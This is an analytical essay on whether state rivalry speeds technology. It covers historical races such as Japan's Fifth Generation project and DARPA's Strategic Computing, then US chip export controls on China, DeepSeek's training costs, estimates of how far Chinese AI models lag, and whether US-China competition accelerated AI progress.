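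Japan was not ahead in AI, but its companies were beating American ones in cars and memory chips, so the threat seemed plausible. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) insist that the FGCS project was basic research to benefit the whole world and was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. This defence is convenient, since the project had no commercial success, but the Japanese had presented their work as open from the start, which many Americans overlooked. The Japanese were partly to blame for the alarm. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the British computer scientist David Warren recalls that their first plan was vague and seemed grandiose.

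Warren credits the perceived Japanese threat with stimulating Britain's Alvey programme and MCC, a research consortium of American companies. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford helped to spread the alarm with a 1983 book about the Japanese challenge. He had co-founded two AI companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which later received some of the money the American government spent in response.

The Japanese project missed many of its goals. In June 1992, the New York Times reported that the computer industry had moved in another direction and that the government was giving the software away to anyone who wanted it (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). Outside experts judged the science more favorably. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised the use of logic to design both machines and software, and the large gains from parallel processing. The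 project also trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

Warren blames the rigid ten-year plan, which made it hard to change direction. The project's own account, *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, describes a more flexible plan, with three stages and a budget that depended on results. Still, the engineers kept to logic programming throughout, even as the industry moved to other approaches.

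### Strategic Computing

The American government responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 1983 to 1993. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) count Japan as one of the initiative's four causes, along with new technical opportunities, President Reagan's military build-up, and the partnership between two DARPA managers, Robert Kahn and Robert Cooper. The Japanese threat was especially useful in Congress, where many members found it more alarming than the Soviet Union. Computer scientists saw it both as a threat and as a way to get more money.

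DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68. Kahn's plan was to develop better chips, faster computers and AI software together, so that each would support the next. Cooper thought that Congress would want something more concrete, and added three military products. The main results, as Roland and Shiman describe them, were these:

| Project | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | A vehicle that drives itself | Cancelled, though related research continued at Carnegie Mellon University |
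| Pilot's Associate | An AI assistant for pilots | Cancelled after producing some useful parts |
| Battle Management | Planning software for the navy | Two working systems |
| Expert systems | One general program for many kinds of expert reasoning | Not achieved |
| Computer vision | Turning camera data into a coherent picture | No reliable method |
| Speech and language | Recognising speech and understanding text | Met or exceeded the goals |
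| Parallel computers | Much faster machines | Worked, but were hard to program |

The programme never produced the promised machine intelligence. Its managers tried at least eight schemes for coordinating the parts and kept none for long. By the early 1990s they had abandoned the original goal and were pursuing faster computers for scientific calculation.

Some parts of Strategic Computing were valuable. A logistics program called DART helped the army in the 1991 Gulf War, and its supporters say that it alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during Strategic Computing. The parallel computers had fewer buyers. John Alic, who reviewed the book in Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, notes that Thinking Machines, the best-known maker, sold 90 percent of its machines to federal agencies or military contractors. The company went bankrupt in 1994. Alic still thought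 it misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, because complex technologies can take decades to produce benefits.

The extra money for the two programmes advanced speech recognition and trained researchers, but it probably didn't bring ChatGPT forward by much. Today's models are neural networks, which learn from huge amounts of data and run on chips descended from those made for video games. Neither Japan nor DARPA had focused mainly on this combination. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of DARPA's goals were premature.

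The race may even have slowed AI for a while. By the early 1990s the field was in an "AI winter", a period when funding falls after inflated promises. Companies' own expert systems had also disappointed them, so the governments were only partly responsible.

DARPA had also overlooked a better opportunity in networking. It had created the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but left networking out of Strategic Computing until the late 1980s. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, published in the Times Higher Education, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support, and wonders what Strategic Computing might have achieved if it had funded networking instead of AI.

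The United States increased its lead over Japan in AI and software during these years. Roland and Shiman give Strategic Computing some of the credit, but note that even some of its supporters thought Japan had chosen the wrong path before the Americans responded.

### Does defence research attract private money?

These cases don't show how private research changes when a government spends more on research. The government could crowd out private research by hiring the same scientists or funding work that companies would have paid for anyway. It could also encourage private research by making new products look possible.

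*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) finds that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm leads to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research there. An early version gave 4.3 percent for defence research, according to ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank. The private research also raised productivity.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses data on industries in many rich countries and on individual firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are about to grow anyway, which would make public money look more effective than it is. To avoid this problem, the three economists used changes in research spending that they could predict from defence budgets. These budgets depend more on wars and threats than on the prospects of a particular industry, which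 makes the study unusually relevant to state rivalry.

Even a small percentage increase in companies' research spending can be a large sum, because companies often spend more on research than governments do. Suppose the government spends $1 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $2 billion. If the government adds $100 million, the companies add $100 million to $120 million. Some of this money may only raise the pay of scientists who are in short supply, but the productivity gains suggest that at least some of it buys more research.

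Moretti and colleagues also find that public research in one country increases private research in the same industry abroad. A government that pays for research to get ahead may therefore help foreign companies follow.

Their results are more encouraging than Kantor and Whalley's, possibly because Apollo had a single goal while defence research covers many technologies. The two studies also measure different things, and neither settles what a government race over AI would do.

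### What carries over to AI

The largest difference today is that companies provide most of the money. Washington could decide how fast to go to the Moon because it paid for almost all the work. In AI, the four biggest corporate spenders planned to invest roughly $2 billion a day in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the budget of Strategic Computing in half a day, or in about a day and a half after adjusting for inflation. A government alarmed by a rival can therefore add much less to the total than it could in 1961, unless it also persuades companies to invest more.

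We cannot use the estimate of crowding in to work out how much more private investment to expect. If it applied to the four companies' investment, a 10 percent rise in the Pentagon's 2026 request for autonomous systems, or about $1.3 billion, would bring in another $36 billion to $44 billion of private money, which is not believable. The estimate is for research, while the companies spend most of their money on buildings and equipment and are already investing heavily for commercial reasons.

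Private money also makes AI less likely to repeat Apollo's decline. NASA depended mainly on the US government, which lost interest once it had won the race to the Moon, whereas AI companies have paying customers who do not care whether China is behind. But if those customers or investors lost confidence, spending could fall sharply even while the two governments were still racing.

Germany, the missile gap and Japan show that a government can hurry because it overestimates a rival or misjudges what the rival wants. So American fear that Beijing is trying to build AGI first could speed up American work even if Beijing is not. Such a mistake may be easier to correct this time, because outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release. But the missile gap suggests that better information does not always stop a programme that is already under way.

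Rivalry should speed up AI most where people already know what to do. Building data centres is like Apollo, since more money and workers can usually get one finished sooner. If AGI mainly needs more of the same chips and training, a frightened government could bring it forward considerably by removing obstacles to construction. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the hydrogen bomb is a better comparison, and extra money would mostly pay for more people to look for that idea.

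## Have American chip controls slowed China?

American chip controls have slowed China, but they have reduced its computing power much more than the quality of its best models. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, yet most estimates put their best models less than a year behind the American ones. Beijing is now responsible for part of the shortage, because in 2026 it held back hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell.

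### Thresholds and workarounds

Chips are the easiest part of AI for a government to withhold. Methods spread through papers and engineers change jobs, but chips are physical goods that have to be shipped, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia's chips are made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Both companies rely on American technology, and the American government claims authority over many foreign products made with it. An American rule can therefore stop a factory in Taiwan from making a chip for Huawei.

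The October 2022 rules covered the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, if it passed two thresholds at once:

- **Calculation.** The chip scored at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
- **Links to other chips.** It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so a slow link wastes time.

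Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the link to 400 and sold the chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the newer H100, which it sold there as the H800. The H800 scored more than three times the calculation threshold, but its slower link made it legal.

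In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link threshold, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip. It also restricted smaller chips with high computing power per square millimetre, since a buyer could combine several of them. Lighter requirements began at a score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Link (gigabytes a second) | Legal to sell to China? |
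|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Not since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | No |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Until April 2025, and again from that summer |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | From January 2026, case by case |

The H20 was more useful than its score suggests because it had faster memory than the H100. To generate an answer, a chip must reread the model's parameters for each new piece of text, so memory speed often limits it more than calculation speed does. This is especially relevant to reasoning models, which generate very long answers. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, then relented in July. By then, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s.

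### The H200s in Hong Kong

Chinese officials responded to the July reversal by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip. They summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip and restricted imports, and sales did not resume.

They did much the same with the H200, a far better chip. Trump agreed to its sale in December 2025, and the Commerce Department published the conditions in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the country. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export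 controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Even so, almost no H200s had reached mainland China by the middle of 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Washington had apparently licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. According to Reuters, about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

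That last number may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the licensed chips to Chinese customers for the quarter to 25 October. If an H200 costs about $27,000, that would pay for fewer than 90,000, so Nvidia must have sold most of the stock in other quarters or not yet recorded it as sales.

If the number is right, Beijing was keeping out computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's expected production for 2026. A government determined to build AGI first would probably have let the chips in. Beijing seems to have decided that its own chip industry mattered more than a year or two of faster AI development.

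On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China but did not explain why. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, had just replaced Jensen Huang, who had spent months lobbying for the sales.

### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. It counts compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that would give the same calculating power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records instead, and finds that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling probably explains part of the difference between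 the two figures for China, since Epoch thinks smuggled chips amount to about 3 percent of the world total.

A falling share does not prove that the controls worked, because American companies were also spending enormous sums. But spending explains only part of the gap. In 2025 analysts expected Chinese capital investment in AI to reach about a fifth of what the four biggest American spenders invested. Yet Chinese companies owned about a fourteenth as much compute as the five largest American owners, or about a ninth if smuggled chips are included. The comparison is crude, because it sets one year's spending against chips bought over several years, but it suggests that Chinese companies get less computing power for their money, which is the effect the controls should have.

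Chinese executives say the same. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Justin Lin, then at Alibaba, estimated that America's computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times as large as China's. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that when Washington tightened its rules in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the change "sets everyone back in China". Lau had little reason to invent a shortage when speaking to investors, although executives may sometimes blame one to excuse their own results.

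### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's best hope of replacing Nvidia, and it is a long way behind. Epoch AI finds that its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much calculation as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei also makes fewer chips:

| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

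Huawei's output therefore comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in theoretical computing power, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. Epoch expects the real gap to be wider because Nvidia's software makes fuller use of its chips. But Huawei is good at connecting many weak chips into one fast system, and for work limited by memory speed, its Ascend chips may perform about as well per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

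Until recently Huawei also depended on foreign parts. A teardown of its best 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled some of these parts and smuggled others. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese companies are learning to make it, but Epoch estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will still have 11 times as much usable memory as China can make for Huawei, and will get about 9 times as much calculation out of each gigabyte. Together, these gaps mean that Huawei would produce about 1 percent of Nvidia's compute if it used only Chinese memory.

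*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is even more pessimistic about Huawei. It claims that increasing production a hundredfold by 2027 would still leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimates, under which a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia ships in 2026. But no serious estimate shows Huawei catching up soon.

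Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes the largest Chinese data centre that Epoch has studied in detail, a site in Inner Mongolia that cost about $6.4 billion and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the American data centre that Epoch ranks as the world's largest.

### Did the controls spur China on?

Critics of the controls usually argue that they push China to build the industry they were supposed to deny it. In May 2024, China set up a third national semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, reported more than 40 times as much revenue in the first half of 2025 as in the same period a year earlier.

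But China was already trying to become self-sufficient before 2022, and set up the first of these funds in 2014. The controls brought Chinese chipmakers new customers. Chinese internet companies used to prefer Nvidia's chips because they were better and had better software, and a domestic manufacturer could not improve its products without large buyers. When Nvidia could no longer sell its best chips in China, some of those companies had to try Chinese ones.

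Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs. He had a commercial interest in saying so, and Epoch's estimates do not support his claim.

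The controls may well give China a stronger chip industry in the long run than it would otherwise have had. But up to 2026, the extra chips China has made because of them have not come close to replacing the American chips it could not buy.

### DeepSeek's efficiency and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a shortage of chips can improve engineering. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which avoids most of the computation. The model also compresses the data it stores about earlier text to save memory. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

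Some of the DeepSeek engineers' choices came directly from the American rules. They trained V3 on H800s, the chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the 2022 threshold. A common way to train a large model is to split each layer's calculations among several chips, but the chips must then exchange a lot of data. The engineers avoided this method when training V3 because the H800's links were too slow.

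Most of the savings would have been worth making even without the chip controls. A company that halves the cost of running a model can serve twice as many customers, whatever chips it owns. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too. Efficiency helps a laboratory get more from its chips, but a rival with more chips still has the advantage once it adopts the same methods.

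The training cost that DeepSeek published for V3 caused a lot of confusion. The company reported the following chip-hours, each being one H800 running for an hour:

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending it to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

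The $2 is an assumed rent, and DeepSeek did not say it had paid this. It did say that the total left out earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. The total also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. At $30,000 each, the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure.

The total also excludes the cost of turning V3 into R1, the reasoning model that alarmed American investors. DeepSeek reported that cost as $294,000 in a *Nature* article in September 2025, again counting only rented chip time.

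The $5.6 million was the cost of one training run, so it was misleading to compare it, as many reports did, with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. A fairer comparison is with another training run. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had an interest in playing down a competitor, wrote in January 2025 that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 was roughly as cheap as one would expect given how fast costs were falling. V3 was cheap, but it did not show that a laboratory could reach the frontier with $5.6 million.

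### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of China's capability lag range from about two months to about eight, mainly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI has published two estimates of how far models lag the frontier, and people often confuse them. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models, from any country, were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that the best Chinese models, open or not, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months.

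The most detailed government estimate is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). NIST is the American standards agency, and CAISI is its centre for testing AI. CAISI tested V4 Pro and several American models on nine benchmarks in five fields, then fitted a statistical model, of a kind used in school examinations, that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

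| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models with the best models | About 3 months |
| January 2026 | Epoch AI | Chinese with American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek's own tests | V4 Pro with American models | About 2 months |
| May 2026 | NIST | V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute (as reported) | Performance on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

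CAISI's result is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and some of the questions were not public. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so it is not a disinterested judge either.

The lag also depends heavily on the subject. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition, but on cyber tasks V4 Pro scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. Overall, on a question V4 Pro would get right half the time, GPT-5.5 would be right more than 90 percent of the time.

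A later test found a similar weakness. In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their tests included ExploitBench, which gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2 percent.

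None of these estimates shows a clear trend in the lag, which should be growing if the controls were hurting Chinese models more every year. This is the best argument that the controls have done little to slow China's laboratories.

### Why a short lag does not settle it

Chinese laboratories were behind before the controls began in October 2022, so even a long lag would not show that the controls had worked. A short lag is just as hard to interpret. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, so its success in early 2025 was little evidence about the effect of the stricter rules of 2023. Chinese laboratories have also been able to make up for chips they could not buy through smuggling, renting and distillation.

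**Smuggling.** Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China and three times as much as all the H20s it had legally imported. Epoch starts with prosecutions and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Epoch then has to guess how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. It assumes that investigators have found about a quarter, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, and checks the result against what reporters have learned about dealers in China. This guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But trade records also look suspicious, since China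 recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American officials had advised that providing computing power was a service, not an export. Companies built data centres across South-East Asia to meet the demand. Epoch's estimate of smuggling excludes these rented chips, and China's laboratories have had more compute than one would estimate by counting the chips in China.

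Renting could also explain some recent evidence of smuggling. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government has never allowed China to buy. Training on Blackwells rented in Malaysia would presumably leave the same patterns as training on ones smuggled into China.

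The Commerce Department moved to close this route in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million points, on the same scale as the 2022 score. That is about 750 H100s. The cluster that trained V3 would have been almost three times the limit, but the 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1's extra training would have been under it if the data centre had no other Chinese customers.

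Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this limit have 90 days to get a licence. The department also claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes as surprising. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it cannot have influenced any of the lag estimates above. If Chinese laboratories relied heavily on rented chips, their models should begin to fall further behind in 2027.

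**Distillation.** Training a model on a stronger model's answers saves much of the trial and error that went into building the stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It attributed about 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. For its *Nature* article, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, though V3 had learned from web pages that included text written by AI models.

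Outsiders cannot check most of this, because only the companies have the records. Distillation of some kind is also common among American developers, so the dispute is partly about whose permission a developer needs. Anthropic argues that its findings support the chip controls, since a laboratory needs chips to distil on a large scale. But distillation lets a laboratory achieve more with the same number of chips, and export rules on hardware do not stop it from querying another company's model. A short lag also does not show that a laboratory could take the lead, because one that depends on distillation can follow closely for years without being able to do so.

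### Who wants what

Supporters of tighter controls argue that China's chip shortage is the main American advantage and that selling it chips would give that advantage away. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Amodei wants to keep the lead over China "as large as possible", partly so that American companies could slow down without falling behind. The researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer.

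Supporters of chip sales want China to depend on American chips. Chinese programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips will find it expensive to switch, while every sale Nvidia loses could give Huawei money and experience. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that American companies would do "a disservice to our country" by giving up the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler defended the H200 sales as good for American technology.

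The argument for dependence currently has two weaknesses. Memory supply, not demand, limits Huawei's output, so Nvidia's sales would mostly add to China's compute rather than replace Huawei's sales. This could change towards 2030 as Chinese memory production grows. The argument also requires Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 suggests that it clearly sees the danger of dependence.

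Supporters and opponents of the controls both have money at stake. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls restrain. In November 2025 Amazon and Microsoft supported a bill that would have given American customers priority for advanced chips, which both companies need in huge quantities. Nvidia wants to sell in China again, and the American government would collect a quarter of the value of each H200 shipment. In China, Huawei gains when Nvidia is kept out, while Tencent and Alibaba would rather buy Nvidia's better chips.

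Nvidia may lose less than its lobbying implied. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Kress said the rule would not affect total revenue because other customers were already waiting. If she is right, every chip China does not get goes to another buyer, most likely an American company.

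## Has the rivalry made AI progress faster worldwide?

Rivalry between the United States and China has probably sped up AI progress slightly worldwide, but competition among American companies seems to have sped it up much more. Frontier models began improving faster during 2024, before any Chinese model had worried American executives.

The rivalry could speed progress through extra investment, lighter regulation, faster responses to a rival's releases, and the methods and open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. It could also slow progress by keeping chips from capable laboratories, driving scientists away, encouraging secrecy, and leading the two countries to duplicate each other's work.

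### The week after R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but investors did not react until the following Monday, after the company's chatbot had become popular. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value that day, its largest loss ever, and the whole market lost about $1 trillion, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to DeepSeek AI hype*. Energy shares fell too. As The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* explains, R1 seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power. Investors therefore expected a Chinese success to reduce American spending, whereas in an arms race one side's success leads the other to spend more.

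Donald Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a positive development and "a wakeup call for our industries", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). Sam Altman of OpenAI praised the model, especially for its price, and promised much better ones. His post, reproduced in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025), ends "we will pull up some releases". This is the clearest statement by the head of an American laboratory that a Chinese competitor made his company move faster.

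It is less clear what OpenAI brought forward. It released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, four days after Altman's post. But it had announced o3-mini and the larger o3 on 20 December, a month before R1, and Altman had said then that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January. BGR, a technology site, guessed that the promised releases had something to do with o3. The full o3 did not come out until 16 April, although Altman had said it would follow soon after o3-mini. OpenAI may have hurried other products, but o3, its most important at the time, was not early.

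Altman also wrote that OpenAI would continue with its research roadmap, which does not suggest a change in the research. A company can release a finished model a month earlier without speeding up its research. Earlier releases might still speed up progress indirectly, because competitors can see what works and start copying it sooner.

R1 had a more visible effect on prices and openness. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (pieces of text) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. OpenAI priced o3-mini at $4.40, 63 percent below the original price of its predecessor, and let people without a subscription use it. In June it cut the price of o3 by 80 percent. But OpenAI's prices were already falling, with its main model going from $60 to $10 between March 2023 and August 2024, and lower prices do little to make the most advanced models more capable.

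On the day OpenAI released o3-mini, Altman told Reddit users that the company had been on the wrong side of history over open models. In August it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The larger one scored about 9 points lower on Epoch AI's capability index than GPT-5, which came out two days later. DeepSeek's R1 probably helped persuade OpenAI to release the weights of a model weaker than its best, but this changed what OpenAI shared more than it sped up progress.

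### When progress sped up

On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit places the bend at 8 April 2024. Record scores rose about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year after it.

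The date is uncertain because the estimate rests on only seventeen models. Epoch AI's 90 percent range runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. But even August 2024 is five months before R1 was released.

The main policy events do not fit much better:

| Event | Date | Position relative to Epoch AI's range |
|---|---|---|
| First chip controls | October 2022 | Five months before it |
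| Tighter chip controls; Biden's AI order | October 2023 | Within it |
| Trump's repeal of Biden's order; R1 | January 2025 | Five months after it |
| Trump's AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Eleven months after it |

Biden's order added reporting requirements for American developers, so it is unlikely to have sped up their work. The tighter chip controls may have left a few more chips for American buyers, but this could not have nearly doubled the pace of progress within six months.

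Reasoning models explain the acceleration better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. Three of the measures showed a clear acceleration, and the curve that predicted them best had one line for ordinary models and a separate one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to August 2026, puts the rate of improvement at 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 points a year for the others.

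The acceleration may not extend to all AI abilities. The three measures that showed it consist largely of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and laboratories can easily train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, in which a model gets only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

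A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, argues that reasoning models came too late to explain the faster trend. It dates the change to February or March 2024, but OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September, and several non-reasoning models were already on the faster trend.

The method probably explains part of this puzzle. Epoch AI's first analysis used a line that could bend but not jump. If scores jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, such a line would have to bend earlier to reach the higher scores in time. The later analysis supports this explanation. Its two separate lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, seven months before the first reasoning model. The true change may therefore have come in September, which is still four months before R1.

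OpenAI was also working on reasoning when it had no close Chinese rival. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal project called Q*, which later led to o1. The best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data at that point, Yi-34B, scored 117, while GPT-4 scored 126, a gap of nearly a year and a half at the pace of progress then. In the theory of innovation races, effort peaks when rivals are evenly matched, and OpenAI's closest rivals in late 2023 were Google and Anthropic.

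R1 scored 140, between o1-preview (136) and the full o1 (143), so it did not set a record. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose by about 13 points a year, which is close to the overall trend for reasoning models. There is no sign of further acceleration after R1, but only two reasoning models had set records before it, so a modest change in the trend would be impossible to detect.

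### OpenAI's closest rivals

All 13 reasoning models that set a record on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. In about half of these changes, according to Epoch AI's data, a company replaced its own model, and in the rest one American company overtook another.

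Epoch AI's scores also give some idea of who would have reached each level if OpenAI had not:

| Score | OpenAI | First other American company | First Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | December 2024 (o1) | February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | May 2025 (updated R1) |
| 145 | April 2025 (o3) | June 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | November 2025 (Kimi K2 Thinking) |
| 150 | August 2025 (GPT-5) | November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | April 2026 (GLM-5.1) |
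| 155 | December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | April 2026 (Claude Opus 4.7) | July 2026 (Kimi K3) |

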